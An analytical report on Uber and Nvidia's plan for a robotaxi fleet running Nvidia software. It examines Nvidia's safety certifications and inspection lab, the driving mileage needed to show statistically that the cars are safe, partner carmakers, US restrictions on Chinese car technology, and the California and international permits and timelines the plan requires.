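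The safety report lists hardware certificates only for Orin, not for Thor. Nvidia describes Halos Core as certified and compliant with ASIL D but does not name the certifier. Halos Core also includes TensorRT Edge-LLM, the software that runs distilled Alpamayo models on Thor. Nvidia calls its support for two other components, CUDA and TensorRT, "safety-certified", but describes Edge-LLM only as an open-source framework.

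The last row of the table is the most relevant to robotaxis, because it concerns Nvidia's Level 4 system on Hyperion 10 and covers all three standards. TÜV Rheinland assessed Nvidia's plans for managing safety and testing the system. This is useful, since a bad plan would produce bad evidence. But a company can pass such an assessment before its car has driven a mile, so passing doesn't show that the car is safe.

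Certifying the operating system doesn't show that the car drives safely either. The operating system runs each program on time and keeps programs from interfering with one another. If Alpamayo plans a path through a red light, an operating system that works perfectly will still deliver that plan to the controller promptly and without errors.

Huang blurred this distinction in the January keynote when he said the Mercedes system had "every line of code safety certified". The published certificates don't support that claim. Nvidia also calls the classical driving system "safety-certified", but the closest entry in its safety report is TÜV Rheinland's assessment of DRIVE AV under the United Nations rules. The report may not list every certificate, so Nvidia could clear this up by publishing the certificate it means.

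### Nvidia's inspection lab

Nvidia also runs the Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab, which checks whether other companies have connected their products correctly to Nvidia's. A lidar maker can have the lab inspect its sensor, and a carmaker can have it inspect a whole vehicle design.

An inspection starts with a meeting at which the lab gives the customer its checklists, according to NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI*. A series of audits follows, each ending with a list of unresolved points, and the lab then issues a report. A product that passes can be called "Halos Certified". Nvidia says the label means its own experts have reviewed the design and documents, and that final certification by an outside agency is a separate step.

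Nvidia announced that ten companies joined the lab in March 2026, including the carmaker Lucid, the lidar makers Hesai and AEye, the parts supplier Valeo and the self-driving truck company Gatik. The German parts supplier Bosch is also a member. By the time Nvidia extended Halos to robots, the lab included more than 40 manufacturers, certification bodies and safety vendors, according to GGBA, an agency that promotes investment in western Switzerland.

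The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States has accredited the lab. ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026) presents this as an advance in "independent assurance", but ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) classes the lab as a "Type C (second party)" body. Under the international standard for inspection bodies, independent third parties are Type A. A Type C body can belong to a company that designs or supplies the kind of product it inspects, provided it keeps the inspection work suitably separate.

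According to ANAB's certificate, for most of its automotive work the lab reviews documents to check that a product meets Nvidia's own requirements, which Nvidia bases on the ISO standards. Riccardo Mariani, the contact person on the certificate, also co-wrote Nvidia's framework for evaluating safety. This is acceptable for a Type C body, but it shows how close the inspectors are to the people whose system they help promote.

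The lab is still useful for finding integration mistakes. Nvidia's engineers would be well placed to notice, for example, if a carmaker connected both Thor computers to the same power supply. Outside certifiers can also use the lab's reports, and the Swiss company CertX recognises them. But the main question for the Uber fleet is how well Nvidia's own software drives, and the lab can't determine that by reviewing a partner's documents.

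The accreditation expires on 2 January 2027, a few months before Uber's first Nvidia-driven cars are due. Nvidia will presumably renew it.

### How much driving would prove it

The most direct proof of safety would be to drive a very long way without killing anyone. The calculation is short. If a car causes r deaths per mile on average, the chance of no deaths in n miles is approximately

e^(−rn)

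For a high death rate, a long run without a death would be very unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would give such a good result less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression to 0.05 gives rn = 3.0, so after n miles without a death, the upper limit on the death rate is

r = 3/n

In the United States, about 1.2 people died for every 100 million miles driven in 2024. To show with 95% confidence that a robotaxi is no worse, a company would need 250 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 0.000000012). A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles per year, would take five years to cover that distance. The human rate has been falling, and if it reached 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet would need about 273 million miles.

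One death would lengthen the test without proving that the cars are dangerous. The upper limit on the death rate would become 4.7/n, so the fleet would need to drive about 395 million miles in total. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving the first 250 million miles without a death, while a fleet ten times safer would have a 74% chance.

Nvidia aims to be safer than the average human driver. Topan and colleagues suggest a limit of one death per 10 million to 100 million hours of driving, about a tenth of the rate they estimate for human drivers. They set the limit below the human rate partly because the human figures include impaired drivers.

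| What the fleet has to show | Driving needed | Time for 1,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, with no deaths | 250 million miles | 5 years |
| The same, with one death | 395 million miles | 8 years |
| Ten times better, with no deaths | 2.5 billion miles | 50 years |
| At most one serious conflict at a junction in 20,000 hours, with none observed | 60,000 hours, or 1.8 million miles at 30 mph | 2 weeks |

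The last row adapts an example target that Topan and colleagues wrote for supervised driving. Testing it takes much less driving because the event is far more common than a death.

The same is true of less serious crashes. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash every 2 million miles. They would have about 25 over 50 million miles, the distance the 1,000 cars would cover in a year. If the robotaxis had 10, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Waymo has already driven far enough for such comparisons.

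Injury crashes are an imperfect guide to deaths, though. A car could avoid low-speed collisions very well and still have a rare fault that makes it fail to detect a stationary lorry on a motorway. Comparisons with the national death rate can also mislead, because that rate includes fast rural roads. A robotaxi that stays on slow city streets should have a lower rate even if it drives no better than a person. And if engineers replace the driving model halfway through the test, the earlier miles are weaker evidence about the car now on the road.

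A car can also be safe on average but dangerous to one group. Topan and colleagues cite the safety researcher Philip Koopman's example of a car that is safer than human drivers overall but has most of its accidents with pedestrians in high-visibility vests. Regulators might reasonably reject such a car, even though it would save lives in total.

### Nvidia's way of gathering evidence

No developer can drive billions of miles before launching, so Nvidia proposes to test many smaller claims. In one Level 4 example from Topan and colleagues, the cameras should make an error about an obstacle relevant to a lane change no more than once in 10,000 hours. About 30,000 hours without such an error would support that claim. If the radar and lidar also missed the obstacle in one of every 1,000 such cases, all the sensors would fail together once in 10 million hours, a rate nobody could test directly.

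Multiplying the failure rates works only if the failures are independent. Heavy rain can degrade cameras, lidar and, to a lesser extent, radar at the same time, so the real rate of joint failures could be many times higher than the calculated one. Engineers need to look for such common causes, and certificates for the separate parts won't reveal them.

Topan and colleagues also want the test drives to match the driving customers will do. Test drives mostly on motorways can't support a claim about city junctions. To reduce the computing, engineers can pick out only the junctions from 60,000 hours of recordings and simulate variations, such as a faster approach or a parked van that hides the crossing traffic. They should also replay real drives in the simulator with the same software and measure how far the results differ from what happened on the road.

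Software then searches the simulated drives for failures. Nvidia tunes it to err toward false alarms, because missing a real failure is worse, and people review what it flags. Every step, including the automatic labeling, can introduce errors, and Topan and colleagues say the safety case has to account for them.

In October 2026 Nvidia launched Halos SAFE, which combines simulation, tests of the car's hardware and software, road tests and monitoring of cars already in service, according to Jiemian's *英伟达推出自动驾驶安全评估框架，奔驰、沃尔沃等车企加速布局L3及L4自动驾驶* (2026). It appears to be a more developed version of the framework that Topan and colleagues describe. Nvidia's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* presents Halos SAFE as a way for customers to generate evidence for their own safety cases.

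Nvidia has published far less evidence about its own Level 4 driving. According to its safety report, a trained safety driver is always ready to take over during road tests and a second person monitors the software. Neither that report nor the evaluation framework gives the number of Level 4 miles driven, crashes or interventions. The framework's figures are targets rather than results, and TÜV Rheinland assessed plans.

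Much of the evidence will therefore have to come from Uber's service itself. If 100 cars each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would need about four months to complete the 60,000 hours in the table and 50 years to cover 250 million miles.

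## Which carmakers and ride-hailing firms use Hyperion

Nvidia has announced dozens of partners for DRIVE Hyperion, but some carmakers use only the hardware and write their own driving software, and others combine it with software from a developer such as Wayve or Nuro. Only the few that also use Nvidia's driving software, DRIVE AV (or the Alpamayo Stack, probably its newer name), could supply cars for Uber's all-Nvidia fleet.

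### Who takes what

The table covers the main partners Nvidia has named since October 2025.

| Firm | Vehicle | Driving software | Stage | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz, with Uber | S-Class | Nvidia DRIVE AV | In development | None |
| Bolt, with Lucid | At least 25,000 future Lucids | Nvidia Alpamayo Stack | Planned | Data collection in Madrid, 2027 |
| Volvo Cars | Future models | Nvidia Alpamayo Stack | In development | None |
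| Lucid, with Uber | Gravity | Nuro | Driverless tests | Public launch in early 2027 |
| Nissan, with Uber | Leaf | Wayve | Prototype | Tokyo pilot, late 2026 |
| Stellantis, with Uber | Not named | Wayve | In development | Production in 2028 |
| Isuzu | Bus | TIER IV | In development | None |
| VinFast | Not named | Autobrains | In development | None |
| Uber in Munich | Not named | Autobrains | Planned | Late 2026 |
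| Grab | GXR | WeRide | Planned | None |
| Hyundai and Kia | Selected models | Their own | In development | None |
| Volkswagen | ID. Buzz AD | Open to several developers | Shown in October 2026 | None |
| BYD | Not named | Not disclosed | In development | None |
| Geely | Not named | Not disclosed | In development | None |
| Foxconn | Not named | Not disclosed | Planned | Service in Taiwan, 2028 |
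| HUMAIN, in Saudi Arabia | Not named | Not disclosed | Planned | None |
| Lyft | Not named | Not disclosed | Planned | None |

Only three of these projects use Nvidia's own driving software, and only the Mercedes one involves Uber.

Nvidia sometimes blurs the line between the Hyperion hardware and its own driving software. Its June 2026 release described Hyperion as including that software, DRIVE AV, yet two of the projects in the same release use software from Autobrains. Foxconn plans to start with airport-to-city routes in Taiwan and later follow the island's high-speed rail lines, but Nvidia didn't specify which driving software Foxconn's cars would use.

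Partners can also change their plans. In October 2025 Nvidia said its "full-stack AI technology" would go into Stellantis's robotaxi platforms, as quoted in HotHardware's *NVIDIA & Uber Partner To Accelerate Roll Out Of 100K AI-Powered Robotaxis*. By September 2026 Nvidia was listing Stellantis alongside Wayve, though the earlier phrase is vague enough to cover both arrangements.

Lucid works with two software suppliers. When it agreed in September 2026 to supply cars to Bolt, neither company said who would write the driving software, according to Lambert (2026) in *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software*. Bolt chose Nvidia a month later, while the Lucids for Uber kept Nuro's software. Knowing the carmaker therefore isn't enough to tell whether a car could join the all-Nvidia fleet.

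### The US rule on Chinese car technology

BYD and Geely are two of the largest carmakers on the list, but a federal rule will probably keep their cars out of the first two cities. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule in January 2025 because it was concerned that China or Russia could compel companies to share data from cars on American roads or to allow remote access to them.

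The rule applies to vehicles under 10,001 pounds and covers two kinds of technology. One is the equipment a car uses to communicate, such as its cellular, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth modules. The other is the software that lets a highly automated car operate without a driver. The restrictions arrive in stages:

| From | Restriction |
|---|---|
| Model year 2027 | No imports or sales of cars with connectivity or self-driving software from companies sufficiently linked to China or Russia |
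| Model year 2027 | No sales of new connected cars by manufacturers with such links, even if they build the cars in the United States |
| Model year 2030 (January 2029 for parts without a model year) | No imports of connectivity hardware from companies with such links |

Using an American computer and Nvidia's DRIVE AV software wouldn't exempt a BYD car from the ban on connected cars from Chinese manufacturers. The law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Issues Final Rule to Address Connected Vehicle National Security Concerns* explains that the ban applies regardless of who supplied the hardware or software. Almost any new car counts as connected because it has Bluetooth or a cellular connection.

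Companies can apply for an exemption, and two applicants linked to Geely got opposite answers. In June, *Trump administration bars Polestar from selling new EVs in the US* (Popa, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had turned down the electric-car brand Polestar, although it builds its Polestar 3 in South Carolina. Polestar has to stop selling new cars in the US from model year 2027, according to *Polestar banned from US market under rule targeting China-linked connected vehicles* (Revell, 2026). But *U.S. Bans Polestar From Selling Cars* (King, 2026) points out that Volvo, which was in the same position, received permission to continue. Geely could therefore conceivably get approval for a robotaxi, but building it in the US would not guarantee that.

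The rule also affects American brands. AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026) reported in June that Ford had asked for permission to keep importing the Lincoln Nautilus, which it builds in China. The rule was still in force on 1 December, when Bea's *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned* (2026) described Ford's request.

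Chinese driving software faces the same barrier, which matters for several of Uber's other partners, including Momenta, Pony.ai and WeRide. Software that existed before 17 March 2026 is exempt, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, as long as no company under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction maintains or alters it after that date. The exemption would be of little use for robotaxis because their developers constantly update the software.

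Hogan Lovells also notes that a US company counts as a manufacturer even if it only installs self-driving software in finished cars. If Uber or Nvidia did this, it would probably have to file the yearly declarations that the Bureau of Industry and Security requires of manufacturers. The definition might also allow Geely to supply a car with no connectivity or self-driving software to an American company, which would add both. Uber and Nvidia haven't announced any such plan, and the Commerce Department might not accept it.

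BYD or Geely could still supply cars for the plan's cities in Europe, Australia and Asia, but Uber and Nvidia would then need at least one other model for the United States. Soares explains in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* that Nvidia tailors DRIVE AV to the carmaker's vehicle platforms and sensor configurations. Every extra model therefore adds engineering and testing to an already tight schedule.

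### Cars that could serve California in 2027

Uber and Nvidia still have not named a car for Los Angeles or San Francisco, and the Mercedes S-Class remains the best candidate. Soares describes a "premium, chauffeur-style" service through Uber but gives no city or date. According to *Mercedes-Benz extends Nvidia partnership for automated driving* (Nordqvist, 2026), the two companies again gave no launch date for automated luxury-car services when they extended their partnership in October.

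Mercedes's chief executive, Ola Källenius, rode from San Francisco into Silicon Valley in a test car running Nvidia's software, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*. He called the system "very sophisticated level two", which means a human still had to supervise it. *Mercedes-Benz to Launch Hands-Free Automated Driving in 2027* (Slovick, 2026) reports that Mercedes will begin selling this kind of address-to-address assistance to private buyers in the United States in 2027, the same year Uber hopes to start carrying passengers in a Level 4 version.

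Lucid's Gravity is further along as a robotaxi and is already in driverless tests. But it runs on Nuro's software, and AiSeek's *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests in Four Bay Area Cities* (2026) lists production of the fleet as a step still to come. Lucid could in principle put Nvidia's software in the same car, but it would have to repeat much of the testing, and nothing suggests that it plans to. Lucid's deal with Bolt centers on a smaller platform, and Lambert reports that the first car on it has been delayed to 2027.

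Volkswagen's ID. Buzz AD is a less obvious possibility. In April, S&P Global (2026) reported that Uber and Volkswagen planned to bring the electric van to Uber's app in Los Angeles during 2026. Volkswagen has since shown a version on Hyperion that can work with different driving systems, according to 凤凰网科技. The van is therefore intended for the right city and could probably run DRIVE AV, but neither Volkswagen nor Nvidia has announced that combination.

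The other carmakers are weaker candidates. Stellantis won't start production until 2028, and Nissan is using Wayve. Volvo has chosen Nvidia's software and has permission to sell cars in the United States, but it has described only features for future models and hasn't mentioned a robotaxi.

Uber and Nvidia could meet the first deadline without a production line by converting a few dozen S-Classes by hand for an operator-led launch. Reaching 28 driverless cities would be much harder without a carmaker that builds the vehicles in volume, and no carmaker has announced a production date for a Level 4 car with DRIVE AV.

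### "Every major robotaxi program"

In September 2026 Nvidia claimed that every major robotaxi programme operating at commercial scale "is running on NVIDIA's modular stack". It said the stack spans AI training, simulation and computing in the car, "or a combination of the three". A company that uses Nvidia only for training or simulation could therefore count, even if none of its cars has an Nvidia chip.

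Nvidia lists Tesla only because Tesla trains its neural networks on Nvidia supercomputers. The computers in Tesla's cars use chips that Tesla designed. Zoox, by contrast, uses Nvidia technology in its cars as well as for training and simulation. Pony.ai and WeRide also have Nvidia computers in their newer vehicles.

Nvidia doesn't mention Waymo or China's Baidu in the post, although both run large commercial robotaxi services. The claim could be true if both companies buy some Nvidia chips for training, but Nvidia gives no evidence that they do, and Waymo's sister company Google makes its own AI chips.

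Even if the claim is true, it has little bearing on the Uber plan. Nvidia doesn't list DRIVE AV for any service that already carries passengers, so the list is evidence that developers trust Nvidia's chips, but it isn't evidence that Nvidia's software can run a taxi service.

### A shared platform or control

Nvidia's main argument for Hyperion is that carmakers and software developers shouldn't each have to design and test their own computers and sensor layouts. Nvidia says a shared design lets them validate vehicles faster, learn more from their fleets and expand to new places more easily. For example, an engineer who has checked how Hyperion handles a failed camera in one car can reuse some of that work in the next.

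The savings depend on how similar the cars are. Nvidia's September post lists three lidars for Hyperion 10, but the version announced in 2025 had one, so two "Hyperion 10" cars may have different sensors. The brakes, steering and wiring will also vary between carmakers.

Analysts at Counterpoint Research say Nvidia also hopes to collect data from millions of miles of robotaxi driving to develop and validate its own Level 4 software. They see Hyperion as a shift from separate arrangements with individual carmakers to a standard product with wider appeal.

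Selling computers for the cars would earn Nvidia relatively little. Each Thor computer costs about $3,500, according to Crypto News Navigator, and a Hyperion 10 car has two. A fleet of 100,000 cars would bring in about $700 million, less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2026. Nvidia could earn much more by selling driving software or the data-centre chips to train it.

Carmakers have good reason not to buy everything from Nvidia, because brands that use the same driving software can't compete on how well their cars drive. Hyundai is developing its own software on Hyperion, and its strategy chief, Heung-Soo Kim, said the partnership would strengthen its "differentiated technological competitiveness", according to IT-Online. Even carmakers that buy Nvidia's driving software use some of their own technology. Mercedes uses its own operating system, MB.OS, and Volvo will combine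 Nvidia's software with its own safety systems.

Developing driving software in-house is expensive, however. Fortune (2026) reported that Rivian, an electric-car maker that is developing its own and will supply cars to Uber, told investors it no longer expected to make a profit in 2027, as measured by EBITDA, because of its spending on autonomy. A smaller carmaker may not be able to afford such spending. Hyperion lets carmakers compromise by buying the hardware and choosing the software separately.

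Independent developers also argue that Nvidia's approach may not be the best. When Autobrains joined the June expansion, its chief executive, Igal Raichelgauz, said automated driving "will not scale by relying on a single model". He was promoting his own product, and DRIVE AV doesn't rely on a single model either, since a classical system runs alongside Alpamayo. But a carmaker that can switch developers faces less risk if one approach fails.

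Nvidia also competes with some of its customers. Wayve and Nuro build their systems on Nvidia's computers, and their robotaxis will appear in the same Uber app as cars running DRIVE AV. If Nvidia favoured its own software, for instance by giving it new chips earlier, those developers would have a reason to look for another supplier. Supporting them helps Nvidia sell more hardware but also gives carmakers alternatives to DRIVE AV, which leaves fewer cars for the all-Nvidia fleet.

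## The three phases in each city and the permits they need

Uber and Nvidia plan to take every launch city through the same three phases, according to Uber's March release. In the first, a fleet of cars, presumably driven by people, collects data to help train Alpamayo on what Uber calls "city-specific driving nuances", which in San Francisco might include cable cars and very steep junctions. In the second, the "operator-led launch", Nvidia's software drives while a safety operator supervises. In the third, the car runs without an operator.

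The release doesn't give a mileage, error rate or other threshold that the cars must meet before a city moves to the next phase, so the companies can end the data collection whenever they like. In California, they then need approval from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads, with or without a person at the wheel. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may carry passengers and whether the company may charge them.

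### California's permits

Both agencies issue separate permits for testing and for regular service, which they call deployment. The table combines the DMV's regulations with the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*.

| What the car does | DMV permit | CPUC permit | Fares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records streets while a person drives | None | None | No passengers |
| Drives itself with an operator, as a test | Drivered testing | Drivered pilot | No |
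| Drives itself with an operator, as a regular service | Deployment | Drivered deployment | Yes |
| Drives itself with no operator, as a test | Driverless testing | Driverless pilot | No |
| Drives itself with no operator, as a regular service | Deployment | Driverless deployment | Yes |

The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* bans fares in test cars and also bars the manufacturer from receiving compensation for giving the public a ride. Uber therefore probably couldn't make rides free for passengers while paying Nvidia for each one.

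A few test cars giving free rides in each city would meet the first deadline, in the first half of 2027, because an operator-led launch would count and the companies didn't mention fares. For that, they need only the two permits in the second row of the table.

Before a company can apply to test driverless cars, its cars must drive themselves for 50,000 miles under a drivered testing permit, across the whole area and range of conditions in which it wants to operate. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires another 50,000 miles of driverless testing before a driverless car can enter regular service. Expanding the service to a new area requires at least 25,000 more test miles.

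The rules are less clear about what a company must do to charge for rides with an operator on board. Article 3.8 appears to require only the first 50,000 miles if the car needs a person in the driver's seat. But the DMV's summary, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), describes driverless testing as a step before any commercial deployment. Uber and Nvidia would have to settle this with the DMV before promising paid rides in 2027.

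The mileage itself is a low hurdle. Ten cars that each drive 100 miles a day would finish 50,000 miles in 50 days. It is also weak evidence of safety. By the rule that gives an upper limit of 3/n, 50,000 miles without a serious crash would only rule out a rate worse than about one per 17,000 miles. (Trips by private owners of Mercedes cars with Nvidia's Level 2 assistance wouldn't count, because the permits cover only Level 3 and above.)

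The safety case is probably harder. Since April 2026, the DMV has required one even for testing with a safety driver. It must cover cybersecurity, daily operations and three kinds of danger. Nvidia should already have much of the paperwork, because the ISO documents that TÜV Rheinland used to assess its Level 4 plans cover roughly the same three dangers. But to test without a driver, Nvidia would also have to submit data on its crashes, hard braking and system failures in California.

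The DMV has ten business days to tell a company whether its test application is complete, but the regulations set no deadline for the full review that follows. Inside Global Tech explains that before issuing a deployment permit, the DMV must give public notice and be satisfied that the car doesn't pose an "unreasonable risk", a term the regulations leave undefined. The CPUC then makes its own decision. An applicant for paid driverless service must submit a plan for protecting passengers, and the commissioners themselves vote on the application.

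Driverless service also needs people in an office whenever the cars are out. They have to answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds and direct the whole fleet away from an emergency within two minutes of an official's message. Uber could supply the staff, but California would hold the permit holder responsible.

A company with a permit can still lose part of its service area. Before April 2026 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Now it can also reduce a company's fleet, area or hours, or require a person in the car. In November the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways after several incidents, calling its cars there an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).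 Nvidia's software may well face closer scrutiny on freeway driving as a result, and without freeways many trips across Los Angeles would be too slow to sell.

### Who holds which permit

The DMV issues its permits to a "manufacturer", which can be a carmaker, a developer of driving software or a company that installs such software in somebody else's cars. Nvidia or a carmaker such as Mercedes could therefore apply for the Uber fleet's permits. The safety operators can be contractors, so Uber could employ them without holding a testing permit.

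Nvidia had the first permit it needs in 2025 and may still have it. The table draws on the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (March 2025), the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued*, and later reports about Nuro.

| Company | Drivered testing | Driverless testing | Deployment | CPUC permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Yes | No | No | None listed |
| Uber | No | No | No | None listed |
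| Mercedes-Benz | Yes | No | Level 3 only | None listed |
| Nuro | Yes | Yes | Yes, in two counties at up to 35 mph | Drivered pilot |
| Zoox | Yes | Yes | No | Both pilots |
| Waymo | Yes | Yes | Yes | All four |

Mercedes's deployment permit applies to a system that drives on freeways in daylight at up to 40 mph, with a person ready to take over, so it wouldn't cover a taxi service.

Companies may have gained permits since these lists were made. The CPUC's list lacks the permit Nuro received in May 2026, so Nvidia's absence from it isn't strong evidence that Nvidia has no permit. The DMV's list had 30 companies with permits to test with a driver, and by June 2026 there were 36, according to the Assembly's paper. Lucid or Volkswagen, which weren't on the older list, could be among the additions. Volkswagen has filed comments in the CPUC's current review of its rules, which suggests it is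 interested in carrying passengers in California. The number of companies with driverless testing permits was six on both dates, so Nvidia probably hadn't obtained one by June.

According to *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a manufacturer that wants to carry passengers must apply to the CPUC as a charter-party carrier, the category that includes limousine companies. Nuro, not Uber, obtained the permits for the Lucid robotaxis in Uber's app. If the Nvidia fleet follows that model, Nvidia or Mercedes would have to become a licensed passenger carrier, unless another company with a DMV permit took on that role.

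The carrier also has to own or lease the cars it uses. Khosrowshahi has said that investment funds might eventually own Uber's robotaxis. The funds would then have to lease them to the permit holder. The CPUC has made exceptions for cars that belong to a carrier's parent company, and Commissioner Baker proposed in September letting staff grant them without a vote. These exceptions wouldn't help here, because neither Uber nor a fund is Nvidia's parent.

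### Has data collection started?

Neither Uber nor Nvidia has announced that data-collection cars for the plan are on the road in Los Angeles or San Francisco, but the companies could have been recording for months without appearing in any public record. A person can drive a car fitted with cameras without an automated-driving permit, and the DMV's annual mileage figures leave out testing below Level 3, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026).

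Nvidia's software has also been used in the Bay Area already, where Källenius rode from San Francisco into Silicon Valley in a Mercedes running it. Los Angeles is the more doubtful of the two cities. An announcement in Los Angeles, or a new permit for Nvidia or Mercedes, would be the most useful early sign that the plan is on schedule.

### How long other companies took

Waymo and Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, are the two companies that have received permission to charge for driverless rides in California. The dates below come mainly from the CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status* (2026). The Robot Report covered Cruise's first driverless permit.

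| | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Permit for free driverless rides | June 2021 | November 2022 |
| Application to charge fares | 5 November 2021 | 12 December 2022 |
| Approval | 2 June 2022 | 10 August 2023 |
| Wait after applying | 7 months | 8 months |
| From free to paid driverless rides | 12 months | 9 months |

Cruise was testing with safety drivers in California by 2015, and Google's cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, by 2010. Counting from those tests, Cruise took about seven years to reach paid driverless rides and Waymo about thirteen. Nvidia should be able to move faster, because those companies had to develop much of the technology as they went and California had no rules for driverless cars until 2018.

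Even then, the first service may be small. The CPUC approved Cruise's paid rides for 30 cars on selected San Francisco streets, from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., at no more than 30 mph and not in heavy rain or fog. Cruise later expanded, but in October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another driver had knocked her into its path. The DMV withdrew Cruise's driverless permits amid claims that the company had misrepresented the crash. Cruise never got them back, and General Motors stopped funding the service in 2024.

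Nuro's work with Lucid and Uber is a better guide to the current pace. Nuro began supervised tests of the Lucid car in December 2025, and selected Uber employees were taking rides by April 2026, according to Future Transport-News' *Nuro receives California permit to test robotaxi passenger service*. Awan (2026) reported that Nuro received its driverless testing permit in April and its permit to carry passengers with a safety driver in May. It removed the safety drivers in November and plans to open the service to the public in the first quarter of 2027, according to Gil (2026), in *Uber's Robotaxis Are Going Fully Driverless in the Bay Area*.

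Nuro therefore got permission to carry passengers five months after its first supervised tests, and started driverless testing after eleven. If it keeps to its planned date, it will launch 13 to 15 months after those first tests. Nuro began driverless testing seven months after California permitted it, so the delay presumably came from the car, the software or Nuro's own caution. The schedule has also slipped. When Nuro got its passenger permit, InsideEVs' *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Get California Permit That Tesla Hasn't Even Applied For* still forecast commercial driverless rides by the end of 2026.

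If Nvidia began supervised tests of the Uber fleet in January 2027 and matched Nuro's pace, it could carry passengers with an operator on board in June, just in time. Driverless tests would start in December 2027, and a driverless public service would open between February and April 2028. Nvidia could go faster if it has already tested more in the two cities than it has announced. But Nuro had advantages too, including nearly 100 test cars, a vehicle it had already chosen and several years of experience with driverless delivery robots in California.

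A company doesn't always get approvals faster as it gains experience. The CPUC took about six weeks to approve an expansion of Waymo's service in 2024 and just under eight weeks to approve another in 2025. Waymo's next request covered the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and Southern California down to the Mexican border, as well as a new vehicle. According to *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026), Waymo filed it in January 2026 and waited until 14 August for approval, although the DMV had approved the same areas the year before.

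Local opposition could slow the rollout further. KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles* reports that ride-hail drivers and local officials urged the CPUC to give local leaders control over driverless cars. If the CPUC or the legislature agreed, a service across the Bay Area might need approval from dozens of towns.

### 26 cities in 18 months

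Even if "by 2028" means the end of 2028, Uber and Nvidia have only 18 months after mid-2027 to open the other 26 cities, or about 1.4 a month. If the first two cities open with operators, all 28 must become driverless in the same period, or almost 1.6 a month.

The companies can prepare many cities at once, so the pace isn't impossible in itself. The main constraint is how long each city takes, because that determines how early work on the last one has to start. The table assumes that the 26 cities open at a steady rate.

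| Time to prepare a city for driverless service | Latest start for the last city | Cities in preparation at once |
|---|---|---|
| 15 months | End of September 2027 | About 22 |
| 12 months | End of December 2027 | About 17 |
| 6 months | End of June 2028 | About 9 |

If Nvidia prepared cities at roughly Nuro's pace, it would have to start work in every remaining city within three months of the first launch, before it had learned much from carrying passengers. It could wait for those lessons only if it cut the preparation time to about six months. This may be feasible once the software works well in several similar cities. But each city needs its own recordings, operators and depot, and many will need new permits under a different country's law.

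### Approval in Europe, Asia and Australia

Germany has had a law for Level 4 cars since 2021. The Federal Motor Transport Authority has to approve the vehicle, and then an authority in the federal state has to approve the area where it will run. The operator must have a qualified person watching remotely, who can switch the car off or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs a transport licence. Driverless taxis are therefore legal in principle, but a company approved for Munich needs separate approval to run in Berlin.

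Uber's Munich programme won't use Nvidia's driving software. The only European work with that software that has a start date is data collection for Bolt, which Lambert reported will begin in Madrid in 2027. If that date is a fair sign of when the software will be ready for Europe, Uber's European cities would have between one and two years to get from the first recordings to driverless service.

Japan has allowed Level 4 services since April 2023. The transport ministry checks the vehicle. The prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the local police, asks the mayor for an opinion and then decides whether the service can run. Taxi companies also need a licence, so Uber usually works with existing companies. The cars in Uber's planned Tokyo pilot run on Wayve's software, so any approval for the pilot would not carry over to Nvidia's.

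Australia is the hardest of the three to schedule. Its state laws were written for human drivers, and companies have tested automated cars under state permits and exemptions. In 2022, transport ministers agreed on the outline of a national law that would make a company legally responsible for how its cars drive. As of 2024, the federal government aimed to have the law in force in 2026. Uber and Nvidia have promised driverless service on the continent by 2028, so they need at least one Australian city. If the law is delayed, they would have to rely on a state exemption.

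## What Uber supplies, what it pays for and its other robotaxi partners

Once a city has approved robotaxis, Uber wants to arrange their passengers, charging, cleaning and funding for any company whose software can drive. On its August 2026 earnings call, Uber said it aimed to become "the world's leading commercialization platform for autonomous vehicles". It said that robotaxis, unlike AI models, are physical, regulated machines that have to launch market by market.

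### Finding passengers and looking after cars

According to Transport Topics, Khosrowshahi said a robotaxi business needs many things besides a good automated driver, including ways to gather demand, dispatch cars, run and charge the fleet, arrange financing and insurance, and deal with regulators and local communities.

Uber's strongest asset is probably the number of people who already use its app. A new service with 50 cars in a large city has long waits, and people who wait 25 minutes for their first ride may not try a second. In Uber's app, a passenger who is too far from a robotaxi can get a human driver instead.

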